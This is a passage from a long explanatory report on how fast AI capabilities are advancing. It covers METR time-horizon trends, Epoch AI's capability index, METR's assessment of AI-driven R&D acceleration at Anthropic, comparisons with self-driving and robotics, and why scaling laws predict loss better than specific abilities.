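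That measure has since become less useful, because it is a poor test of whether a picture matches the request or shows hands with the right number of fingers. Many comparisons now rely on people choosing between two images, which ranks current generators against each other but doesn't give a long-run rate of improvement.

The evidence on video generation comes mainly from product launches. In early 2023, public generators made distorted clips of a few seconds. OpenAI showed clips of up to a minute from its Sora model in February 2024, and Google's Veo 3 added matching speech and sound in May 2025. The clips have clearly improved, but companies choose what to show and when, so we can't judge from launches whether progress is speeding up.

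### The falling price of a fixed score

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate the cost halves every three and a quarter months.

In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months, so this example is far from typical. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

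### A bend in the capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, covers a longer period than any one of them. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of 90%.

As a rough check, the published scores rise from 109 for Google's GLaM (December 2021) to 127 for GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) and 154 for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). That is about 8 points a year, then about 17. The earlier scores are much less certain, though. The confidence interval is 18 points wide for the original GPT-4 and 7 for Gemini 3 Pro. The size of the speed-up therefore depends heavily on a slow period that Epoch AI could measure only roughly.

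A bend in one index could also come from how it is built. So in its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. Here y is the score, t is time and the other letters are fitted constants.

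| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a new pace, or both |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one break | A change of pace at some date |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
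| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Pace grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite score at a finite date |

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted scores not used to fit them. For ECI, it first fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with later scores. It then added the next data point and repeated the process. Its main measure, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the following six months.

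To guard against flukes, Epoch AI selected the models in four different ways, partly because companies now release models more often, which alone can look like faster progress. It also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a block of days, would change which curve fit best.

Three of the four measures had accelerated. Across those three, the reasoning split gave the best predictions. It showed a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. The split may not be due to reasoning alone, because over the same few months developers also started using more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and more computing power for each answer.

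Several of the accelerating curves predicted individual measures well, so the study is much better evidence that the pace rose than of what it will do next. For example, a hyperbola and a pair of straight lines can both fit the past few years but give very different forecasts for 2028.

Progress on the WeirdML benchmark showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on these conditions in training. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change of pace.

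### From seven months to three and a half

METR first estimated that the time horizons of models released from 2019 to early 2025 doubled about every seven months, based on its original set of 170 tasks. It noted at the time that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but it had only six models from that period. Epoch AI later dated a 40% acceleration in the trend to October 2024.

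METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. METR left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. A trend line from 2019 to 2026 therefore combines results from two sets of tasks.

The chart then stopped at Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR added it in May 2026 but warned that the test tasks were too short to measure such models reliably. The next update came on 20 November, when METR's tests of newer public models were published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set added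 much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. On this set, the time horizon of frontier models is doubling about every 3.6 months, and models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 10-fold. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 293 minutes. A year later, the frontier would have reached about 16 hours on the slower trend and about 49 hours on the faster one. A working week is about 40 hours, so the new result fits the faster trend much better.

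Most of the drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 came before the November update. News reports put the doubling time on the earlier chart at about four months, a figure that covers its recent models rather than the whole series since 2019. The update mainly shows that the faster pace continued on longer tasks.

The horizons for individual models are still very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on the January tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the figures for how long humans take on long tasks are more often guesses.

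The doubling time is more robust than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human task times, which METR had treated as exact. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a large systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the doubling time would be wrong as well.

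The stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found unusually easy for models to cross, doesn't explain the acceleration either. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023, and o3 was already past the stretch in April 2025, at 110 minutes. The easy stretch therefore inflated the earlier pace, and correcting for it would, if anything, make the later pace look faster by comparison.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

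Public models can show that progress has sped up but reveal little about why. In 2026 Anthropic let METR look at its internal data, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment in detail.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a team at Anthropic equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

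METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Some news reports simplified the comparison, such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which compares the current pace with that of a year ago rather than with METR's 19-month baseline.

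The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes some unreleased models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The speed-up falls from 1.9 for Anthropic's models to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

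METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described early signs that it soon might.

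Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure what it meant, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

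METR disclosed some other weaknesses. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

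The AECI estimate is decent evidence that Anthropic has sped up, because it has an uncertainty interval and METR tried other analyses. The 80% figure is a judgment by people in a good position to know, so it should carry less weight.

### A one-time change or a loop?

A company can double its pace of progress once by adopting a better way of training models, then continue at the new pace. If its models help build better models, which help even more with the next ones, the pace can keep rising. These two cases look much the same in the first year.

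The simplest one-time explanation is that the scores jumped to a higher level. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that the model may have scored so well because Anthropic used more computing power than the trend would predict. Later models might then return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would exaggerate the jump.

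The public models fit this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that from those models alone, you could conclude that Mythos was a single step up, with the same pace before and after. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out, because they continue to climb faster than the old trend. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the same chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found something in between, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

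The slope may also have changed only once at each company. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that now includes a response to METR's assessment, points out that the 2024 acceleration occurred at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration until late 2025, when theirs was about the same size. On this account, each company doubled its pace once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic did later.

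Epoch AI's scores support the part about 2024. OpenAI's scores rose by about 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4o in May 2024, then by about 15 points a year until GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Anthropic's rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and at almost the same rate from then until Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. These figures are rough because they depend on the models at each end, but the contrast is too large to ignore. It is therefore risky to attribute Anthropic's later speed-up to AI assistance just because AI assistance was increasing at the time.

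The case for a loop starts from how much help researchers would need to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this from the public version of METR's assessment. Cotra did not work on the project or see the redacted parts. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each used to contribute half and compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

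Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need computing power. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers work through them faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

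The agreement between those two numbers depends partly on how much weight the calculation gives to labour. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the same calculation would give a factor of between 2.8 and 5.2 before the adjustment for harder ideas. People are also poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and counts of code are no better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. For the third quarter, Anthropic reported more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae (2026). Progress in capability scores did not speed up by nearly that much.

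If the extra help does compound, the consequences would be very large. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and they shortened their forecasts mainly because of METR's assessment. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details.

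Both explanations could be partly right. Reinforcement learning may have started Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance may now sustain it, which would fit METR's remark that other factors mattered more at the beginning. AECI is rising by about 29 points a year. If that rate holds steady, it would favour a one-time change, though not decisively, because Cotra's argument implies that as ideas get harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. A rate well above 29 would be hard to explain without a feedback loop.

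### Tasks without an answer key

The evidence for acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics. In those fields a computer can run the code or check the answer, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. This training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to show. Epoch AI warns that its finding may not extend to such tasks, and METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks.

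Progress doesn't always speed up on tasks that a computer can score. A computer also scores WeirdML, yet progress on it stayed linear. Progress sped up on tasks that developers could train for and chose to. Naam (2026) goes further, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real research work.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the results.

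Two tasks are too few to show how fast models' judgment is improving, and METR has no earlier results on them for comparison. The tasks are still relevant to whether AI research can speed itself up, because that research involves choosing which experiments are worth running, and this choice often can't be checked the way an experiment's result can. If models remain weak at choosing, people will still have to do it, which will limit how fast the research can go.

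## Do foundation models advance faster than other fields of AI today?

METR's time-horizon charts cover programming and similar work, so they can't show whether language models are improving faster than self-driving cars or robots. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same measure to other fields, comparing nine benchmarks, most of them for language models, with records of Tesla's driving software.

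### Nine benchmarks and Tesla's driving records

For the most part METR reused scores that other people had published. Most public leaderboards give only one overall percentage for each model, which is too little to work out both the time horizon h and the slope β. Where METR had results for single tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, it fitted both. Elsewhere it assumed the average slope from its own software tasks, about 0.6, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. It also allowed for lucky guesses:

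P(success) = c + (1 − c) σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here c is the chance of guessing right, which is 25% on a question with four options. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success without guessing by about 1.8.

The shortcut can misestimate a model's horizon if the assumed slope is wrong. In a hypothetical test without multiple-choice questions, a third of the tasks take people 15 minutes, a third take an hour and a third take four hours. A model that scores 70% has a horizon of about 3 hours 20 minutes if the slope is 0.6, but about 2 hours 25 minutes if the slope is twice as steep. METR saw this error on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, where the shortcut made one model's horizon much too long. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method.

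For driving, METR used a different calculation, based on Tesla owners' records of how far the software drives between disengagements, the moments when a person takes over. METR converted distance into time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If failures come at a constant rate, k minutes apart on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance falls to 50% at t = k ln 2, or about 0.69k.

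In July 2025 the owners' tracker showed a critical disengagement roughly every 340 miles, according to Fortune (2025). If half of those miles are in cities, driving all 340 takes eight and a half hours, which gives a horizon of just under six hours.

METR found horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes in programming, maths contests and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. On tasks that required clicking through programs and web pages, models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. In one sample of failed attempts at these tasks, more than three-quarters involved a misplaced mouse click. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate a horizon grows by about half in a year, compared with eightfold if it doubles every four months.

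Doubling the time horizon is a different achievement in driving than in programming. An hour of driving is much like sixty separate minutes, so a longer horizon mostly means fewer mistakes per mile. But an hour-long programming task usually requires planning that a one-minute task doesn't.

METR acknowledged that its data was weak. Many of the benchmarks had no record of how long people take, so Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 maths problems and estimated the programming times from memories of preparing for job interviews. METR also warned that people may create benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect quick progress, which would leave slow fields underrepresented. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid jobs in the United States, hardly appear. Tesla's software was the only self-driving system in the study. METR thought Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was probably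 far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed to calculate a horizon.

### Self-driving since 2025

Tesla's software seems to have improved faster since then. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a personal blog's reanalysis of the owners' data from June 2026, puts the average distance between critical disengagements at 395 miles for version 13 and about 1,950 miles for version 14. It fits a doubling time of just under a year, still about three times as long as the recent doubling time for software tasks.

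The fit uses six data points and gives the newest versions the most weight. Its 90% prediction interval spans a factor of about 100 by 2032. The tracker's volunteers are not typical drivers, and small samples can badly distort the results. For example, an early release of version 14 appeared to go 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements, mainly because few people had driven it.

Crash records suggest the opposite. The pseudonymous blogger Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 414 airbag crashes off the highway in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% in a year, and argues that crashes are rising faster than miles driven. Some of this rise may come from a shift towards city driving. The crash and disengagement records could also both be right, because a driver who has stopped paying attention takes over less often, which lengthens the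 distance between disengagements and makes a crash more likely.

Tesla's robotaxis have driven little without a human supervisor. Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that they had covered 380,000 unsupervised miles by July 2026. Tesla's Cybercab service then had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. That count doesn't give a crash rate without the service's mileage.

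Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These results apply only to city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

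Waymo's rate of improvement is harder to judge. Its reduction in serious crashes was 92% at an earlier update, after about 170 million miles, and is now 95%. The 95% figure means roughly three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, so a single crash changes it by almost two percentage points. The reduction in airbag crashes, which are more common, went from 83% to 82%. Both figures include all miles since the service began, so they would be slow to show recent improvement.

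California's quarterly data are more sensitive. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 6.0 collisions per million miles for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest rate in seven quarters. The second quarter's figures work out to about 10. But Waymo's cars needed remote help as often as before, at 4.9 times per 1,000 miles.

Waymo's growth as a business depends on cars, maps, permits and customers as well as on how well the cars drive. The company was already claiming thousands of miles between interventions in 2017. Nine years later it served 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California its rides rose 50% in the year to September 2026. At that rate they would double in about 20 months.

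### General models at the controls of a robot

Robotics has the shortest doubling time of any of these fields, though the AI involved was not built for robots. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) connected nine general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to a real two-armed robot. At each step, a model received camera images and the positions of the arms, then chose where each gripper should go and how wide to open it. Ordinary geometry software calculated the joint angles.

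The six tasks included stacking bowls, putting the cap on a pen and loading a small safe. The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and settings, and ran each task 20 times per combination, for a total of 120 trials per combination. Each trial allowed at most 40 actions. Models could earn partial credit. In the safe task, for example, putting in one of three objects earned 25%, putting in all three earned 75%, and also closing the lid earned 100%.

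Leet and colleagues then took the models that had set a record and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their average scores, as METR does with time horizons. The scores doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 60 days.

That rate can't continue for long on this test. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%, so at the fitted rate a new model would reach the maximum about eight weeks later. The estimate is also uncertain because it depends on Gemini 4 Argon's record. That model beat Claude Opus 5.5 by only 0.13 points, and it set a record in only 45% of the samples when the researchers resampled the trials. Without that record, the doubling time is closer to 42 days.

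The score also depends as much on economy of movement as on skill. Most models kept making progress until they ran out of actions or did something irreversible, such as knocking an object off the table. Two of the weaker models closed their grippers on nothing in about 60% of attempts, compared with about a third for most of the stronger ones. All the models would almost certainly have finished more tasks with more than 40 actions, but Leet and colleagues kept the limit because a robot that needs twenty minutes to stack bowls has little practical use. The grading may also contain errors, because GPT-6 Astra marked the trials from video and was itself one of the models tested.

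Four months of scores from general models can't show how quickly specialised robot AI is improving. A simulated test compares the two directly at one date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, gave GPT-6 Astra 2,100 trials on the 42 tasks of RoboDojo, a robot benchmark, without any extra training. It completed 22.5% of them on average, more than any of the 40 specialised systems on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, managed 0.9% with the same controls. The best specialised system, DM0.5, averaged 19.3%, but its strengths were very different:

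| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31% | 2% |
| Generalisation | 31% | 11% |
| Memory | 39% | 47% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8% | 20% |
| Precision | 4% | 17% |

Astra did well on tasks where the hard part was understanding the request. It solved simple equations with blocks in 40% of trials, where no specialised system scored above zero, but it never inserted tubes in a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of trials. The comparison also favoured the language models, because Zhang and colleagues gave them, but not the specialised systems, a written description of each task and its scoring stages.

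General models are also slow at controlling robots. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on a set of real-robot tasks. Astra scored 88% when it chose each movement live and 41% when it wrote a program in advance for the robot to run, but the live attempts took a median of 12.8 minutes, against 3.8 for the program. One remedy is to combine a general model with a specialised one. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra and π0.5, a specialised robot model, together scored 48% on part of RoboDojo. They used a little over half as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, as Astra did alone.

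Robotics seems to be catching up mainly by building on foundation models. Even many of the specialised systems contain a general model of images and language that engineers have trained further on robot movements. If developers keep building robots this way, the pace of robotics will depend partly on the pace of foundation models. But precision, speed and safe movement are separate problems that a better language model doesn't necessarily solve.

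### Seeing is still a weak point

Cars and robots depend on vision, and general models still make simple mistakes with images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 86% on a stricter measure that requires a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

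Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on maths and symbol tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 58% of the questions in the final set include an image, so visual mistakes would have been common in any case. The 73% therefore does not measure how often models misread images in ordinary use. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

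But models can improve quickly even where their scores are low. On the strict measure for vision, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 74%, and less than three months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31%, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62%. METR had found the same pattern in computer use, where models started far behind but improved about as fast as they did elsewhere.

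### Similar gains in efficiency, very different spending

The best-known estimates show no clear difference between the rates of algorithmic progress in language and in computer vision, which is evidence against the idea that foundation models are advancing faster because language researchers have better ideas. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result on ImageNet every nine months. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 results from language models and estimated a halving time of eight months.

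The agreement is less exact than it looks because the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 4 to 25 months for vision and from 5 to 14 months for language. The true values could differ by a factor of two or more. The two teams also shared members and used similar methods, so a mistake in the approach could affect both results. Neither study covers reasoning models, and the size of an efficiency gain may depend on how much compute a developer uses. Still, the estimates give no reason to think that language had a special advantage in methods before 2024.

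Training compute differed much more between fields. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Language models used less than the largest models in other fields until they caught up around 2020. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) and GPT-3 (2020) each took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, which is more than a thousand times as many and more than anyone has used to train a Go program.

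Robot models have used far less compute. OpenVLA, an open robot model from 2024, took about 21,500 hours of chip time to train on robot data. In the same year, Meta used about 31 million hours on faster chips to train the largest version of its language model Llama 3.1. The comparison exaggerates the gap because academics made OpenVLA, and they built it on an older Llama model that had itself taken much more compute to train. Robot models are typically built on language models like this, which is another way that spending on language models has helped robotics.

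Methods that halve the compute requirement every nine months give about a 100-fold gain over five years, and halving it every eight months gives about 180-fold. If compute itself grows 4.5-fold a year, the gain over the same period is about 1,800-fold. A field with rapidly growing budgets and average ideas would therefore easily overtake a field whose budget is fixed, even if the second field's ideas were slightly better.

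### Why software and mathematics moved first

Money can't be the whole explanation, partly because fast progress caused some of the spending that then caused more progress. Investors paid for larger language models after smaller ones had shown promise. METR was also confident that faster growth in compute had not caused Anthropic's recent speed-up.

Automatic checking of answers probably explains more of the progress since 2024, and the fastest doubling times are in maths and programming, where checking is easiest. The result of a chess game is also easy to check with certainty, but progress in chess took decades. Easy checking seems to produce rapid progress only when developers also have a learning method that can use the results and enough compute to run that method many times.

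Abundant text gave language models a head start. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, whereas OpenVLA learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations, which people had to collect with real machines. Lack of data is a weaker explanation for slower progress in self-driving. Tesla sent version 14.2 of its software to about 1.5 million cars, so it has plenty of video, but most driving is uneventful and the software can learn little from more of it.

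Self-driving software takes longer to test as it improves, because its failures become rarer. At one critical disengagement every 1,950 miles, it takes almost 60,000 miles of driving to observe 30 of them. Measuring serious injuries takes much more driving, since Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.7 million miles. By contrast, developers can test a language model on thousands of programming problems in parallel and get the results within hours.

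Physical tests can also do damage. Zhang and colleagues stopped their trials of Astra on a real robot after 33 attempts because it kept commanding unsafe movements that broke equipment. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026, and it needed California's approval in August before expanding to Sacramento and San Diego. Such delays slow the technology and give regulators something to examine before it spreads.

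The clearest difference between foundation models and narrow AI is how many tasks a single improvement affects. After AlexNet, engineers needed four years to build a neural network that could diagnose eye disease as well as an expert. GPT-6 Astra came out on 4 September 2026, and on a leaderboard dated 10 September, it did better on average than 40 robot systems that other teams had trained for the purpose. A regulator who followed robotics by watching robot companies would have had little warning.

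## Why is it hard to predict what the next model will be able to do?

A language model learns by predicting the next word or word fragment in a text. Before training a larger model, developers can forecast fairly well how accurate its predictions will be on average. They find it much harder to forecast which tasks the model will be able to do, although that is what a regulator needs to know.

### What scaling laws predict well

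A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. The most widely used one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting each token of a text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the formula also gives the model size and amount of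 data that minimize the loss for a given amount of compute.

A hypothetical model with E = 1.7 and 0.2 in each of the other two terms has a loss of 2.1. If α and β are both 0.3, using ten times the parameters and ten times the data halves both terms and lowers the loss to 1.9, but takes 100 times the compute. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so the typical probability rises from about 12% to 15%. These numbers don't show whether the larger model can write a working program or help someone make a poison.

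The regularity is still very useful to developers. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that it moved the field from trial and error towards engineering, because a company can estimate how much a larger model will improve before paying to train it.

The formula's estimates are less precise than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, estimated A at 482, compared with 406 in the original paper. That difference alone is within the margin of error, but the two full sets of constants differ by far more than chance would explain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used the formula to forecast the loss of larger models from smaller ones, and the forecasts got worse as the gap in compute widened.

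Small training runs can also mislead. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they found no usable pattern. With 64 the pattern was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Even then, small errors compounded when they extrapolated. They also describe an expensive mistake in earlier work. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, so companies trained their early language models on too little data. Two years later, the Chinchilla paper found that both should grow at the same rate.

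### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Ganguli and colleagues gave the first clear account of how a model's loss can be predictable while its skills are not. They compared this to the weather, which is harder to forecast for a single day than for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model does, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly.

One clear example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, little better than guessing. The full model, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60%.

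In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of what they call emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger models have. Nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the smaller models' results. Even a model's makers can badly misjudge what scale will do. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's design or training method and suggested a different kind of network. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with about eight times the compute and no such redesign.

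An ability does not appear at a fixed amount of compute. Chinchilla did much better than guessing on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about the same compute. Wei and colleagues add that better data can make an ability appear in a smaller model. The scales at which abilities have appeared are therefore a poor guide to when the next developer's model will have them.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

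Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that much of the abruptness comes from how researchers score the tests. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes all k steps with probability p^k. For a task with 20 steps, this gives:

| Reliability per step | Wrong steps on average | Chance of completing the whole task |
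|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, raising its accuracy per step from 80% to 90% prevents an average of two mistakes per attempt but increases the share of tasks completed by only 11 percentage points. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% prevents slightly fewer mistakes but adds 70 points. A researcher who records only completed tasks would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump.

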